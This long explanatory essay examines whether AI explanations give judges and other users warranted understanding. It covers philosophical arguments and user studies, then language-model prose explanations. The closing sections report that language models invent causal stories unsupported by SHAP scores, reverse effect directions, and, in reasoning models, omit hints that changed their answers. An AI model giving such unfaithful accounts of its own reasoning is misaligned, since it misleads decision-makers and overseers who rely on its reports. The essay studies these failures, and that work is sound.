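The judge may also know facts about the case that the model lacks. If she has a letter from the hospital, she can see from the line about missed court dates that the letter bears on the largest contribution to the score. The letter would have mattered less if the line had named the defendant's age instead. The explanation is useful here because it directs her to something she can check, and she would lose that benefit if she stopped looking because the explanation seemed plausible.

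Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about past errors to the explanation. For example, users might read that the model is right 90 percent of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature. The judge might see the model's accuracy in past cases where missed court dates topped the list. The explanation would then depend on more than the model, so the theorem would not apply.

### An experiment with simulated explanations

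To study the role of intuition, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people in the United States to predict whether eight individuals earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Each profile described either someone aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree or someone aged 46 to 49 who had left education after middle school. Participants saw a prediction, supposedly from an AI model, and an explanation that highlighted either age or education. The researchers had in fact written the predictions and explanations themselves to control how well these fitted people's intuitions.

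One group of 136 people saw the ordinary labels. Before starting, they answered questions about what affects income, and 70 of them believed both that education matters more than age and that income rises with each. For a second group of 106, the researchers replaced the labels with "feature A" and "feature B", so that knowledge about jobs and schooling was of little use.

People without meaningful labels agreed with the predictions 70.64 percent of the time, compared with 54.32 percent for those with labels. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that people rely more on a model when they have no intuitions of their own. But half of the predictions were designed to go against common beliefs about income, so people who could read the labels had good reason to reject about half of them. The appendix also reports that agreement in the unlabelled group was between 39 and 49 percent for each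 type of profile, which cannot average to 70.64. If the appendix is correct, removing the labels lowered agreement.

The results for the 70 people with the expected beliefs are more consistent:

| Prediction | Education highlighted | Age highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Young graduate earns more than $50,000, older person less | 90.71% agreed | 83.57% agreed |
| Young graduate earns less than $50,000, older person more | 22.14% agreed | 25.00% agreed |

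The top row isolates the effect of the explanation because the predictions are identical. Highlighting education fits the participants' beliefs, but highlighting age does not, since it implies that someone earns a lot because she is 24. The better-fitting explanation raised agreement by about 7 points (127 agreeing answers out of 140 instead of 117), which is statistically significant. Most of the increase came from the profiles of young graduates.

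Whether participants found the prediction itself plausible mattered far more, changing agreement by 59 to 69 points. Chen and colleagues point out that these larger differences don't show whether the explanations had any effect, because they would appear even if everyone had ignored the highlighted feature. The explanation made little difference when people already doubted the prediction (bottom row).

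The study measured agreement with a simulated model, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether participants were right to agree more. They had no information about how often plausible explanations accompanied correct predictions. But they were told in the instructions that the AI was imperfect and that the explanation might help them spot its mistakes, which may have encouraged them to treat an odd explanation as a warning.

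Chen and colleagues say that the experiment does not directly test their theorems. They present it as support for the converse idea, that researchers who spell out what people believe can predict how an explanation will affect those people. Counting how often people agree with a prediction could not confirm or refute the theorems, because they are about what information an explanation contains.

### Whether a simplified explanation can give understanding

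The theorems assume that the explanation comes from the model, but not that it describes the model completely. Any explanation short enough for a courtroom leaves things out, and many also distort how the model works. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can gain real understanding from such an explanation.

Boris Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations produced after the fact by separate software give only "ersatz understanding". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* recounts an example Babic gave in a panel discussion. A judge denies parole, and a clerk says the reason was that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. That reason fits the case but would not help anyone predict the next decision. Babic also objects that several such explanations can fit the same decision, and that they can change when new data arrive.

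Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection and reconstructs it in three premises: the explaining software computes something different from the original model, it sometimes gives different predictions, and an explanation with both faults probably does not provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third because successful scientific models have the same faults.

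The ideal gas law assumes that molecules do not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related, so a student who learns the law understands something real about gases. Biologists likewise explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by using a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide how sharing benefits the bats that share over repeated encounters.

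Fleisher thinks a method like LIME can work in the same way. LIME changes the inputs of a case slightly, records how the model responds, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula treats minor features as if they had no effect, which helps a reader see which features matter in similar cases. In a well-known example, LIME revealed that a classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Anyone who looked at those photographs could tell the animal from the snow, so they had the knowledge that Chen and colleagues' theorem requires.

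The orange shirt is therefore a weak analogy for LIME, which would try other shirts and find that the decision stayed the same. It is a better analogy for software that gives a reason without testing whether it affects the model's output. On Fleisher's view, the judge can gain some understanding of the score from a line that omits small contributions, if missed court dates did drive the score and she can use this information, for example to predict how a change in the record would affect it.

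His defence is limited, however. He concedes that LIME and SHAP can name different features as most important for the same output, and that successful uses may currently be rare. His argument answers one objection to all such explanations, but it doesn't give the judge a reason to accept the one on her screen. He also holds that when a decision deprives someone of a loan, a job or their freedom, the reasons given to that person must be true. If a defendant's age pushed his score into the high range, a simplified explanation that cited missed dates would not be the one he is owed.

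Sullivan wants to separate useful simplifications from deceptive ones. She applies a theory of idealisation according to which a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the result. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. Both contain falsehoods, but the Dutch model distorted something that made a difference. It assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further, so farms got too much of the blame.

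We can therefore test an explanation by removing the features it leaves out and checking whether the model reaches the same decision. Suppose the risk model adds up the contributions of its features. Setting age and job to their average effect then lowers this defendant's score from 40 to 35. If "high risk" starts at 30, the short explanation passes because the missed dates alone account for the rating. If it starts at 38, the explanation fails because the rating also depended on the defendant's age. In 2024 Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied this test to explanation methods. She thinks LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are at risk of failing as idealisations.

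A simplification can also succeed mathematically and still mislead its audience. Unlike physicists, who know when the gas law stops working, people affected by an AI model often do not know where its explanation is inaccurate. Sullivan therefore counts users' recognition of an explanation's limits as part of its success, but nothing in the judge's line indicates that it is a simplification.

Páez reaches a similar position by a different argument in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. He argues that understanding does not require wholly true information. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false. But in an example Páez takes from Duncan Pritchard, a man who blames vandals for a house fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned. The judge is like the engineer if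 missed dates drove the score and only the exact number of points is wrong, but like the man if the model relied on age.

Páez does not expect a parole officer to know as much about a model as a computer scientist does. He holds those who build the explanation responsible for making it as faithful as possible, open about its limits and easy for its intended users to understand. Otherwise, he warns, simplified models can give users a false sense that they understand. He is also sceptical of explanations that only show which inputs go with which outputs, because a pattern in past data may not hold in future. For example, a judge who has learned such a pattern may misinterpret missed court dates after the court starts sending text reminders, because a missed date no longer means what it used to.

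These arguments concern how well the judge can understand the model. Whether she can learn from it why defendants miss court is a separate issue. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to such learning is "link uncertainty", a lack of outside evidence connecting the model to what it is about. She compares two equally opaque neural networks. Doctors can learn from one that recognises skin cancer in photographs, because extensive research already connects a mole's appearance with the disease. But a network that predicts people's sexual orientation from dating profile pictures reveals little about the origins of orientation, because its predictions may depend on grooming and photographic conventions.

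Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions this argument, partly because it is hard to gather evidence for a link without knowing which patterns the model uses, which can't be seen in an opaque model. Still, if Sullivan is right, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the risk score would not improve the judge's understanding of defendants. For that, she would need research on why people miss court, such as interviews with defendants or experiments with reminders.

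How much evidence a decision-maker needs depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that higher stakes require both stronger outside validation of a model and more transparency about how it works. By that standard, an explanation that is good enough for recommending a film may be far from sufficient for deciding to keep someone in jail.

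## How understanding is measured

To find out whether an explanation has given the judge warranted understanding, researchers have to measure both how well she thinks she understands the model and how well she actually does. They commonly use six measures:

| Measure | What the judge would do |
|---|---|
| Self-rating | Rate how well she understands the model |
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's score for a new defendant |
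| "What if" question | Say what this defendant's score would be with one missed court date instead of two |
| Stating the rule | Write down how the model arrives at its scores |
| Spotting errors | Pick out the scores that are wrong |
| Decision accuracy | Decide whom to release, for comparison with who came back |

Only the self-rating captures felt understanding. The other five are tests, and people can do well on any of them without understanding the model.

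### Asking people how well they understand

Self-ratings are easy to collect. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, a 2026 experiment with 128 people, participants rated their understanding of charts about a third of a point higher when the charts came with an explanation. The higher ratings alone do not show whether participants had learned anything.

Many researchers use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues introduced in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system, so despite its name the scale is meant to measure felt understanding. People rate eight statements, usually from 1 to 5. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces a current version, which begins "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works." The other seven cover satisfaction, detail, completeness,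 usefulness, accuracy, how to use the model, and when to trust it. A judge could give an explanation a high total score because it helps her write up her decision, even if she has little sense of how the model works.

The evidence that the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones is weak. Hoffman and colleagues had eight students and junior researchers rate explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. (Eight items rated from 1 to 5 add up to at most 40, so the team must have scored them differently at that stage.) The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and false statements. People may well give a low rating to an explanation that looks bad and still give a high one to a well-written explanation that misdescribes the model.

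Ratings of understanding are hard to separate from ratings of satisfaction. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), the estimated correlation between satisfaction and understandability was about 0.99. Researchers also don't always ask about the same kind of understanding, and someone can find a chart easy to read but misunderstand the system it describes. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists one item on whether a bar chart is "easy to interpret" and another on whether the person understands how the system assessed a patient's heart.

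### Tests and how people pass them

In forward simulation, a judge who always answers "low" will be right 80 percent of the time if the model rates 80 percent of defendants as low-risk. She will also do well if she ignores the explanation and relies on her own experience, as long as the model tends to agree with her. Her score is informative only when compared with the scores of similar people who took the same test without the explanation.

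"What if" questions change one input and keep the rest, so they are harder to answer from a general impression that a defendant looks risky. Researchers can check the answers by rerunning the model. But a counterfactual explanation already states the answer to one such question, so a participant who gets that question right may only have read the answer in the explanation. A measure in the healthcare review called "error in understanding" has a similar problem. It is the difference between each feature's importance to the model and the importance people assign to it after seeing the explanation. If the same attribution method produced both the explanation and the "true" importances, a small error shows only that people remember the explanation.

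A wrong answer on either kind of test is also ambiguous. Xuan and colleagues point out that testing whether people can predict a model does not establish whether they understood the explanation. People who answer wrongly may have misread it, or read it correctly and found that it lacked the information they needed.

Asking people to state the model's rule in their own words makes guessing harder. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) warns that multiple-choice questions can overestimate understanding, because people may recognise an answer that they could not have produced. Free answers can underestimate it, because some people know more than they can put into words. Graders also have to decide whether a vague phrase counts.

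Spotting errors comes closest to what the judge needs, but she may do it without the explanation. She could tell from the hospital letter alone, for example, that the defendant's score is too high. Researchers also have to count false alarms. If 5 of 20 scores are wrong, a judge who rejects all 20 catches every error but also rejects 15 correct ones.

Decision accuracy matters most to the court, but it is the weakest measure of understanding, because a judge who follows an accurate model without reading anything will be exactly as accurate as the model.

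### Comparing a rating with a test score

Suppose the judge rates her understanding at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. She then predicts whether the model rated 20 new defendants high or low, and gets 12 right. Subtracting 12 from 6 would be meaningless, so both numbers have to go on a common scale, for example one that runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{felt} = \frac{6-1}{7-1} = 0.83 \qquad \text{demonstrated} = \frac{12-10}{20-10} = 0.20$$

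The second formula subtracts 10 because someone guessing would get about 10 of the 20 right. The gap is 0.63. A colleague who rated herself 3 and also got 12 right has a gap of only 0.13.

These figures depend heavily on the conversion and on how hard the questions are. Without the correction for guessing, the judge's test result would be 0.60 and her gap 0.23. With easier questions, she might have got 18 right, and the gap would almost disappear even though she understood the model no better. The conversion also treats a rating of 6 as a claim to be five-sixths of the way to a perfect score, when she may only have meant that she understood the model better than most people would.

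Some researchers would instead express each number as its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations. This method can identify which judges overrate themselves more than others do, but not whether judges overrate themselves in general, because it always makes the average gap zero.

A simpler solution is to ask the judge how many of the 20 questions she expects to get right, which can be compared directly with her score. If she says 17 and gets 12, she has overestimated herself by five questions. However, her estimate is only about this test, which may cover only part of what she thinks she understands.

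### What happens to ratings after a test

Researchers can also get around the problem by having people rate their own understanding repeatedly on one scale, as in the original work on the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) did this with SHAP explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* They told participants what the levels of a seven-point scale meant. Level 1 meant being able to name the features the model uses, level 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and level 7 meant knowing the effect of individual values and how features interact.

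Participants acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's predicted risk of default for each, and colours showed how far each entry had raised or lowered the prediction. They could load more requests or invent their own. They then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results beside the model's outputs. Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers did it alone. The crowd workers also rated their understanding at the start, when they had seen predictions but no explanations.

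| Average self-rating, from 1 to 7 | Moderated (40 people) | Crowd workers (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated participants lowered their ratings by an average of 0.87 points between seeing the explanations and seeing their results, and the crowd workers lowered theirs by 1.11. Ratings fell for 25 of the 40 moderated participants and 77 of the 107 crowd workers. Both groups had reason to lower their ratings, because the moderated participants got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and the crowd workers 2.66, when guessing would have yielded about 1.9.

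The crowd workers' ratings of their own understanding hardly changed while they described the model and predicted its outputs, and fell only when they saw how they had done. Trying to explain something lowered people's ratings in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, but it wasn't enough to do so here for people who worked alone. They spent under four minutes on their explanations, while the moderated participants spent almost ten. A judge who has a few minutes per case and never gets test results is more like the crowd workers.

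The study doesn't show that SHAP caused the overrating. Crowd workers rated themselves 4.33 before they had seen any explanation and 3.64 at the end. Nobody took the test without explanations, so the explanations may also have improved people's real understanding. The test was also demanding. Six of the questions required choosing the correct risk band out of five, and someone who knows which features matter most, as level 4 requires, can still be one band off. The crowd workers missed by 1.22 bands on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

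### Explanations at four levels of faithfulness

Chromik and colleagues used real SHAP scores, so they could not control how faithful the explanations were. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a task that allowed this control. They showed 200 graduates in the UK and the US wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into class A or class B. One stretch of each line determined the class, with a peak for A and a valley for B. The rest of the line was random and full of similar peaks and valleys, so people could hardly find the right stretch unaided. Highlighting marked the part of the line the AI had supposedly used, but participants had to work out what to look for there.

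The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four levels of faithfulness. At 100 percent, the highlighting covered the stretch that decided the AI's answer. At 85, 70 and 55 percent, they shifted the highlighting sideways so that only that percentage of it overlapped with the stretch. The highlighting looked equally convincing at every level. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would give an average score of .500.

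| Faithfulness | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | .237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | .179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | .131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | .125 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 percent than at 100. The comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with anything from a 15-point loss in accuracy to a 2-point gain. Baer and colleagues found no meaningful difference between 70 and 55 percent, and they suggest that understanding collapses below some threshold rather than declining steadily. But accuracy at 70 percent was already so close to chance that it could not have fallen much further.

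The averages don't show how unevenly people did. With fully faithful highlighting, only 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and many others scored near chance, even though the rule was just "peak or valley". When the highlighting was 70 or 55 percent faithful, nobody got more than 15 right, and most scores were close to 10. Less faithful explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule.

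Only 12 of the 23 good predictors named the right rule afterwards. Nine described a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the line, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to associate a highlighted shape with an answer without understanding why it worked, or they may have understood but lacked the words to explain it. Grading error could also account for some of the mismatch between predictions and stated rules, since the two graders initially disagreed on 27 of the 200 written answers. At 85 percent faithfulness, 17 people named the right rule, but only eight of them predicted well. The other nine may have been looking for a peak or valley in a place that was partly wrong.

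Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The scale's creators regard it as validated, but Baer and colleagues do not yet. With fully faithful explanations, 59 percent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55 percent faithfulness, 37 percent agreed. The share who agreed fell by a little over a third, while the group's advantage over guessing fell by almost nine-tenths, from 19 points to 2.5.

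Ratings tracked accuracy only when the explanations were fully faithful. The correlations between the five ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 in that group, and most were near zero in the other groups. Within the fully faithful group, the ratings were somewhat related to accuracy among people who predicted well and almost unrelated among the rest. If this holds more widely, a judge with an unfaithful explanation cannot tell from her sense of understanding that something is wrong.

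That conclusion is tentative. With about 50 people in a group, a correlation is typically off by around 0.14, so differences of this size could be partly chance. Correlations also shrink when everyone scores about the same, as people did at 70 and 55 percent. This matters less at 85 percent, where most correlations had already vanished even though scores still varied a good deal. The experiment also had no group without highlighting, so it cannot show whether poor explanations misled people or just failed to help them.

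### Placebo explanations

A drug trial compares a medicine with a sugar pill because taking any pill can make people feel better. Similarly, researchers can compare an explanation with a placebo, something that looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. The idea goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter asked 120 people at a library copying machine if the experimenter could go first. Some heard no reason, some heard "because I have to make copies", and some heard "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

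| Share who agreed | No reason | "To make copies" | "In a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason seems to have worked as well as the real one for small favours, but not at all for large ones. The small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each, so the rise from 60 to 93 percent means that five more people agreed. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) calculates that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points across both kinds of favour, with a standard error of 11. He adds that Valerie Folkes did not reproduce the result in a partial replication in 1985. Langer's study is a good source for the method but weak evidence about how people respond to reasons, especially when someone's freedom is at stake.

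Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used random feature scores as a placebo in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. Their 796 participants saw bar charts for two models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the one that would be more accurate for New York. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles. Participants saw scores from SHAP, from one of two simple linear models (ridge and lasso), or from a random number generator. They were right in the following percentages of comparisons:

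| Source of the scores | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |

Random scores contain no information, yet people who saw them did clearly better than chance when there were 27 features. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants just picked the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown, which would have been right in six of the ten comparisons. With 27 features, SHAP seems to add almost 20 points when compared with a coin toss, but 9 when compared with the random-score placebo. With 19 features, it adds 3 points over the placebo. Ridge scores, from a type of model that many researchers consider easy to interpret, did best with 19 features and worse than random scores with 27.

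Dinu's team measured people's choices but not their feelings, while *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) measured both. The 189 American participants were asked at what age people with various incomes and lifespans should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. During practice, a third of the participants saw only the correct answer. Another third also got a placebo explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The rest got a usable reason instead, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without help.

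People who had read real reasons missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those given placebo explanations and 2.87 for those given none. The advantage over the placebo was statistically significant, while the advantage over no explanation was significant for the bonus money people earned but not for the error in years. Participants were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were real or placebo, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

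Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction ratings cannot distinguish useful explanations from vacuous ones. That conclusion is fair for satisfaction, but two of the three satisfaction statements were about enjoying the agent. Participants also rated whether the explanations had helped them understand and given them useful insights, which is closer to a measure of felt understanding. On these ratings, the real reasons scored slightly higher than the vacuous explanations, but the study could establish neither a difference nor equivalence. People who did well on the test also tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of −0.32 with error). But participants saw their errors and earnings during the test, before they gave any ratings, so the ratings may reflect how well they had done.

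### When the test is not the real task

In forward simulation, people predict a model's output. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision they care about, such as one a judge makes with the help of a model's scores. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on how well it does so. In one, 183 people looked at photographs of meals and predicted whether a simulated AI would classify fat as making up more than a certain share of the nutrients. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The explanations were either four photographs of meals that the AI had identified as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

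| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | .64 | .64 |
| Predicting the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Deciding with the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding with the AI: accuracy when the AI was wrong | .63 | .48 |

The two explanations were equally good for accuracy on the prediction task, and a designer relying on that task would have slightly preferred the photographs. When asked after real decisions, 63 percent of people preferred the ingredients, so a designer relying on their answers would have chosen those. Yet people with the photographs were much better at noticing the AI's mistakes. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the similar photographs showed plates of fries. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI's recommendations did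 not differ between the two explanations, despite the 15-point difference in noticing mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues think the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and accept the advice. They repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results. But when they interviewed 11 people who thought aloud while making decisions, eight preferred the photographs, as people in the prediction task had. Talking through their reasons probably made them think harder, and the same may be true of the credit card applicants whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed.

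These results are evidence against treating a good simulation score as proof that an explanation will help with decisions. The simulation test may still be useful for measuring how well people understand the model. Baer and colleagues defend it as a minimum requirement, because an explanation that cannot help people predict a model in a simple setting where they have nothing else to go on is unlikely to help them in practice.

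### How much an explanation could improve decisions

A small improvement in decisions is hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement was possible. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) address this in *Explanations are a Means to an End* by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and uses them perfectly. They define three quantities:

- **Theoretic value:** how much better the ideal decision-maker does with all the facts of each case than with only the overall average.
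- **Human-complementary value:** how much of that potential remains once the ideal decision-maker knows what people decide without the explanation.
- **Behavioural value:** how much better real people do with the explanation than without it.

Suppose judges are scored by how often they correctly predict whether a defendant will return. If 70 percent of defendants return, someone who knows nothing else can be right 70 percent of the time by always predicting "will return". Suppose also that the best possible use of the files gives 82 percent accuracy, and the best possible use of the judges' unaided decisions alone gives 76. The theoretic value is then 12 points (82 minus 70), and the human-complementary value is 6 (82 minus 76). If explanations raise the judges' own accuracy from 74 to 75 percent, the behavioural value is 1 point, a small part of the available gain. If the best possible use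 of the files gave only 71 percent, no explanation could achieve much, and a disappointing experimental result would be little evidence about the explanation's quality.

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation of a given task. Guo and colleagues prove that the explanation itself adds nothing for the ideal decision-maker, a result close to Chen and colleagues' theorem. An explanation can help only real people, who overlook information in the file.

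Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 points, compared with 7 points for highlighting random words. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The analysis suggests that explanations did so poorly in the second experiment because they contained almost nothing that people had not already used.

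Decision accuracy can be a misleading measure of understanding. People who saw the random highlighting made better decisions, possibly because it made them read more carefully, even though it could not have taught them how the model worked. Using this measure also requires known outcomes, which a court lacks for the people it detained, and an agreed way to score decisions. A court would have to decide, for example, how many missed hearings are as bad as one needless detention.

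### A design that could show understanding to be unwarranted

None of these experiments can show that an explanation made people overestimate their understanding of a model. Chromik and colleagues tested only people who had seen explanations, Baer and colleagues had no group without highlighting, and Shymanski and colleagues did not ask people how well they expected to do. A stronger experiment would test people with and without explanations and ask both groups how well they expected to do.

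Researchers would first record what each judge believes about why defendants miss court. They would then assign judges at random to see risk scores alone, scores with a placebo sentence, scores with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, or scores with a faithful one. After some practice cases, each judge would rate her understanding of the model and estimate how many of 20 "what if" questions she will get right. The questions would be about changes that no explanation had mentioned, with answers taken from rerunning the model, and she would not see her results until she had finished all her ratings. These invented results show what the researchers would look for:

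| Average, out of 20 | Score only | Placebo | Unfaithful explanation | Faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to get right | 12 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Got right | 11 | 11 | 11 | 15 |

Here, the faithful explanation raised judges' expectations and performance by four questions each, so the added feeling of understanding was warranted. The unfaithful explanation raised expectations just as much but did not improve performance. The placebo had nearly the same effect, which would mean that much of the feeling came from having any explanation at all. If judges with the placebo or the unfaithful explanation had instead expected to get 12 right, like those who saw only the score, there would be much less reason to worry about false understanding.

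The beliefs recorded at the start would show whether judges overestimated their understanding most when the unfaithful explanation matched what they already believed. Finally, the judges would decide past cases with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong. If the judges who expected 16 correct answers and got 11 also followed more of the model's wrong scores than judges who had seen no explanation, their false sense of understanding would be a likely reason.

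## Explanations written in prose by language models

Developers now often have a language model write a paragraph instead of using a fixed template like the line on the judge's screen. They do this in two ways. In the first, a separate prediction model rates the defendant, software calculates the SHAP scores, and a language model turns the scores into prose. In the second, a language model reads the defendant's file, rates him and explains the rating. Anyone who doubts the prose can compare it with SHAP scores only in the first case, because the second doesn't produce them.

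### From a score table to a story

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) distinguishes a description, which restates the SHAP scores, from a narrative, which links the features and the decision as causes and effects. But a SHAP table doesn't show how one feature affects another, so the language model has to supply these links from its general knowledge of people, loans or courts.

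Suppose a language model receives the defendant's scores: +15 for two missed court dates, +8 for being 22 and −3 for a steady job. It might produce a sentence like this invented one: "He ignored two court dates, probably because at 22 he does not yet take the court seriously, though his steady job gives him a reason to stay in town."

| Words in the invented sentence | What the score table supports | What the language model added |
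|---|---|---|
| "ignored two court dates" | Two missed dates raised the estimate by 15 points | He chose not to come |
| "because at 22 he does not yet take the court seriously" | Being 22 raised the estimate by 8 points | His youth explains the missed dates |
| "his steady job gives him a reason to stay in town" | The job lowered the estimate by 3 points | The job affects his plans |

If he missed both dates because he was in hospital, the first two additions are false, even though every number the sentence is based on is correct. A supported version would list only the three contributions, which would be duller and would leave open why he missed court.

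Automatic checks can miss such additions. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a check that uses a language model to extract each feature's rank, direction and value from the prose for comparison with the SHAP table. If everything matches, the check reports that the narrative is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". The invented sentence would pass because it gives the correct features, order, values and directions. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) lists invented facts and the confusion of attribution with causation among the risks of such prose.

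Prose can also distort the size of an effect. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) includes an explanation that GPT-4o wrote for a forecast of a French household's weekly electricity use. The time of year had added 24 kilowatt-hours to the forecast, by far the largest contribution. The explanation gives this number but describes seasonal factors as raising the forecast "slightly". It also includes an assurance that the reader can reasonably trust the prediction, with a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours, but the household used 33 kilowatt-hours more than forecast. The margin came from the forecasting model's typical past error, which many individual errors will exceed.

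Sometimes the prose contradicts the scores. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit-scoring system that passed the four most important features, with the direction of each effect, to a small language model. In one case they audited, the prose described three features as raising the applicant's risk when the scores showed that they lowered it. Pratama and Tseng had instructed the language model to use only these features and to avoid jargon and numerals, but the system did not check the output. One case from phi-2, a language model far weaker than current ones, does not show how often such reversals happen.

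Van den Bulck and colleagues tested stronger models on a larger scale. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education, and had five language models explain the decisions. For each person, the prompt either disclosed a protected attribute such as sex or race, left it out, or replaced it with a different value. The prompts stated that the prediction model had not used these attributes.

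Disclosing the attribute still affected the prose. Groups that have historically faced discrimination, or that stereotypes associate with worse outcomes, got less explanation or a more negative one. Leaving the attribute out mostly removed these differences. The language models also made plausible but false statements about certain feature values that were more common in some groups. Removing that disparity required a more faithful language model. The paragraph a judge reads could therefore treat two groups of defendants differently even if the risk score is unbiased and its SHAP values are correct.

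### A model's account of its own answer

When a language model explains its own answer, the words "because" and "based on" describe a process that nobody has measured. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o predicted whether people earned more than $108,000 a year. The prompt told it to answer yes or no and then explain. A language model produces its text in order, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. The explanation might still name the facts that influenced the answer, but the procedure didn't test whether it did.

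One of these people was a 28-year-old executive who worked 28 hours a week. GPT-4o predicted a high income for her three times, each time with a different instruction: to explain the prediction neutrally, persuasively, or in the style of propaganda. Short hours would normally count against a high income, but each explanation reconciled them with the prediction. The neutral one mentioned the bonuses and stock options that executives often receive. The persuasive one suggested a high hourly wage, and the propagandistic one described the hours as "a strategic choice". Her record contained no information about bonuses, her hourly wage or her reasons for working part-time.

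Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons leave out something important by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a language model rates a defendant as medium-risk, then as high-risk once a researcher adds a note that the prosecutor considers him dangerous. If the explanation for the new rating mentions only missed court dates, it has omitted the note that changed the rating.

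*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

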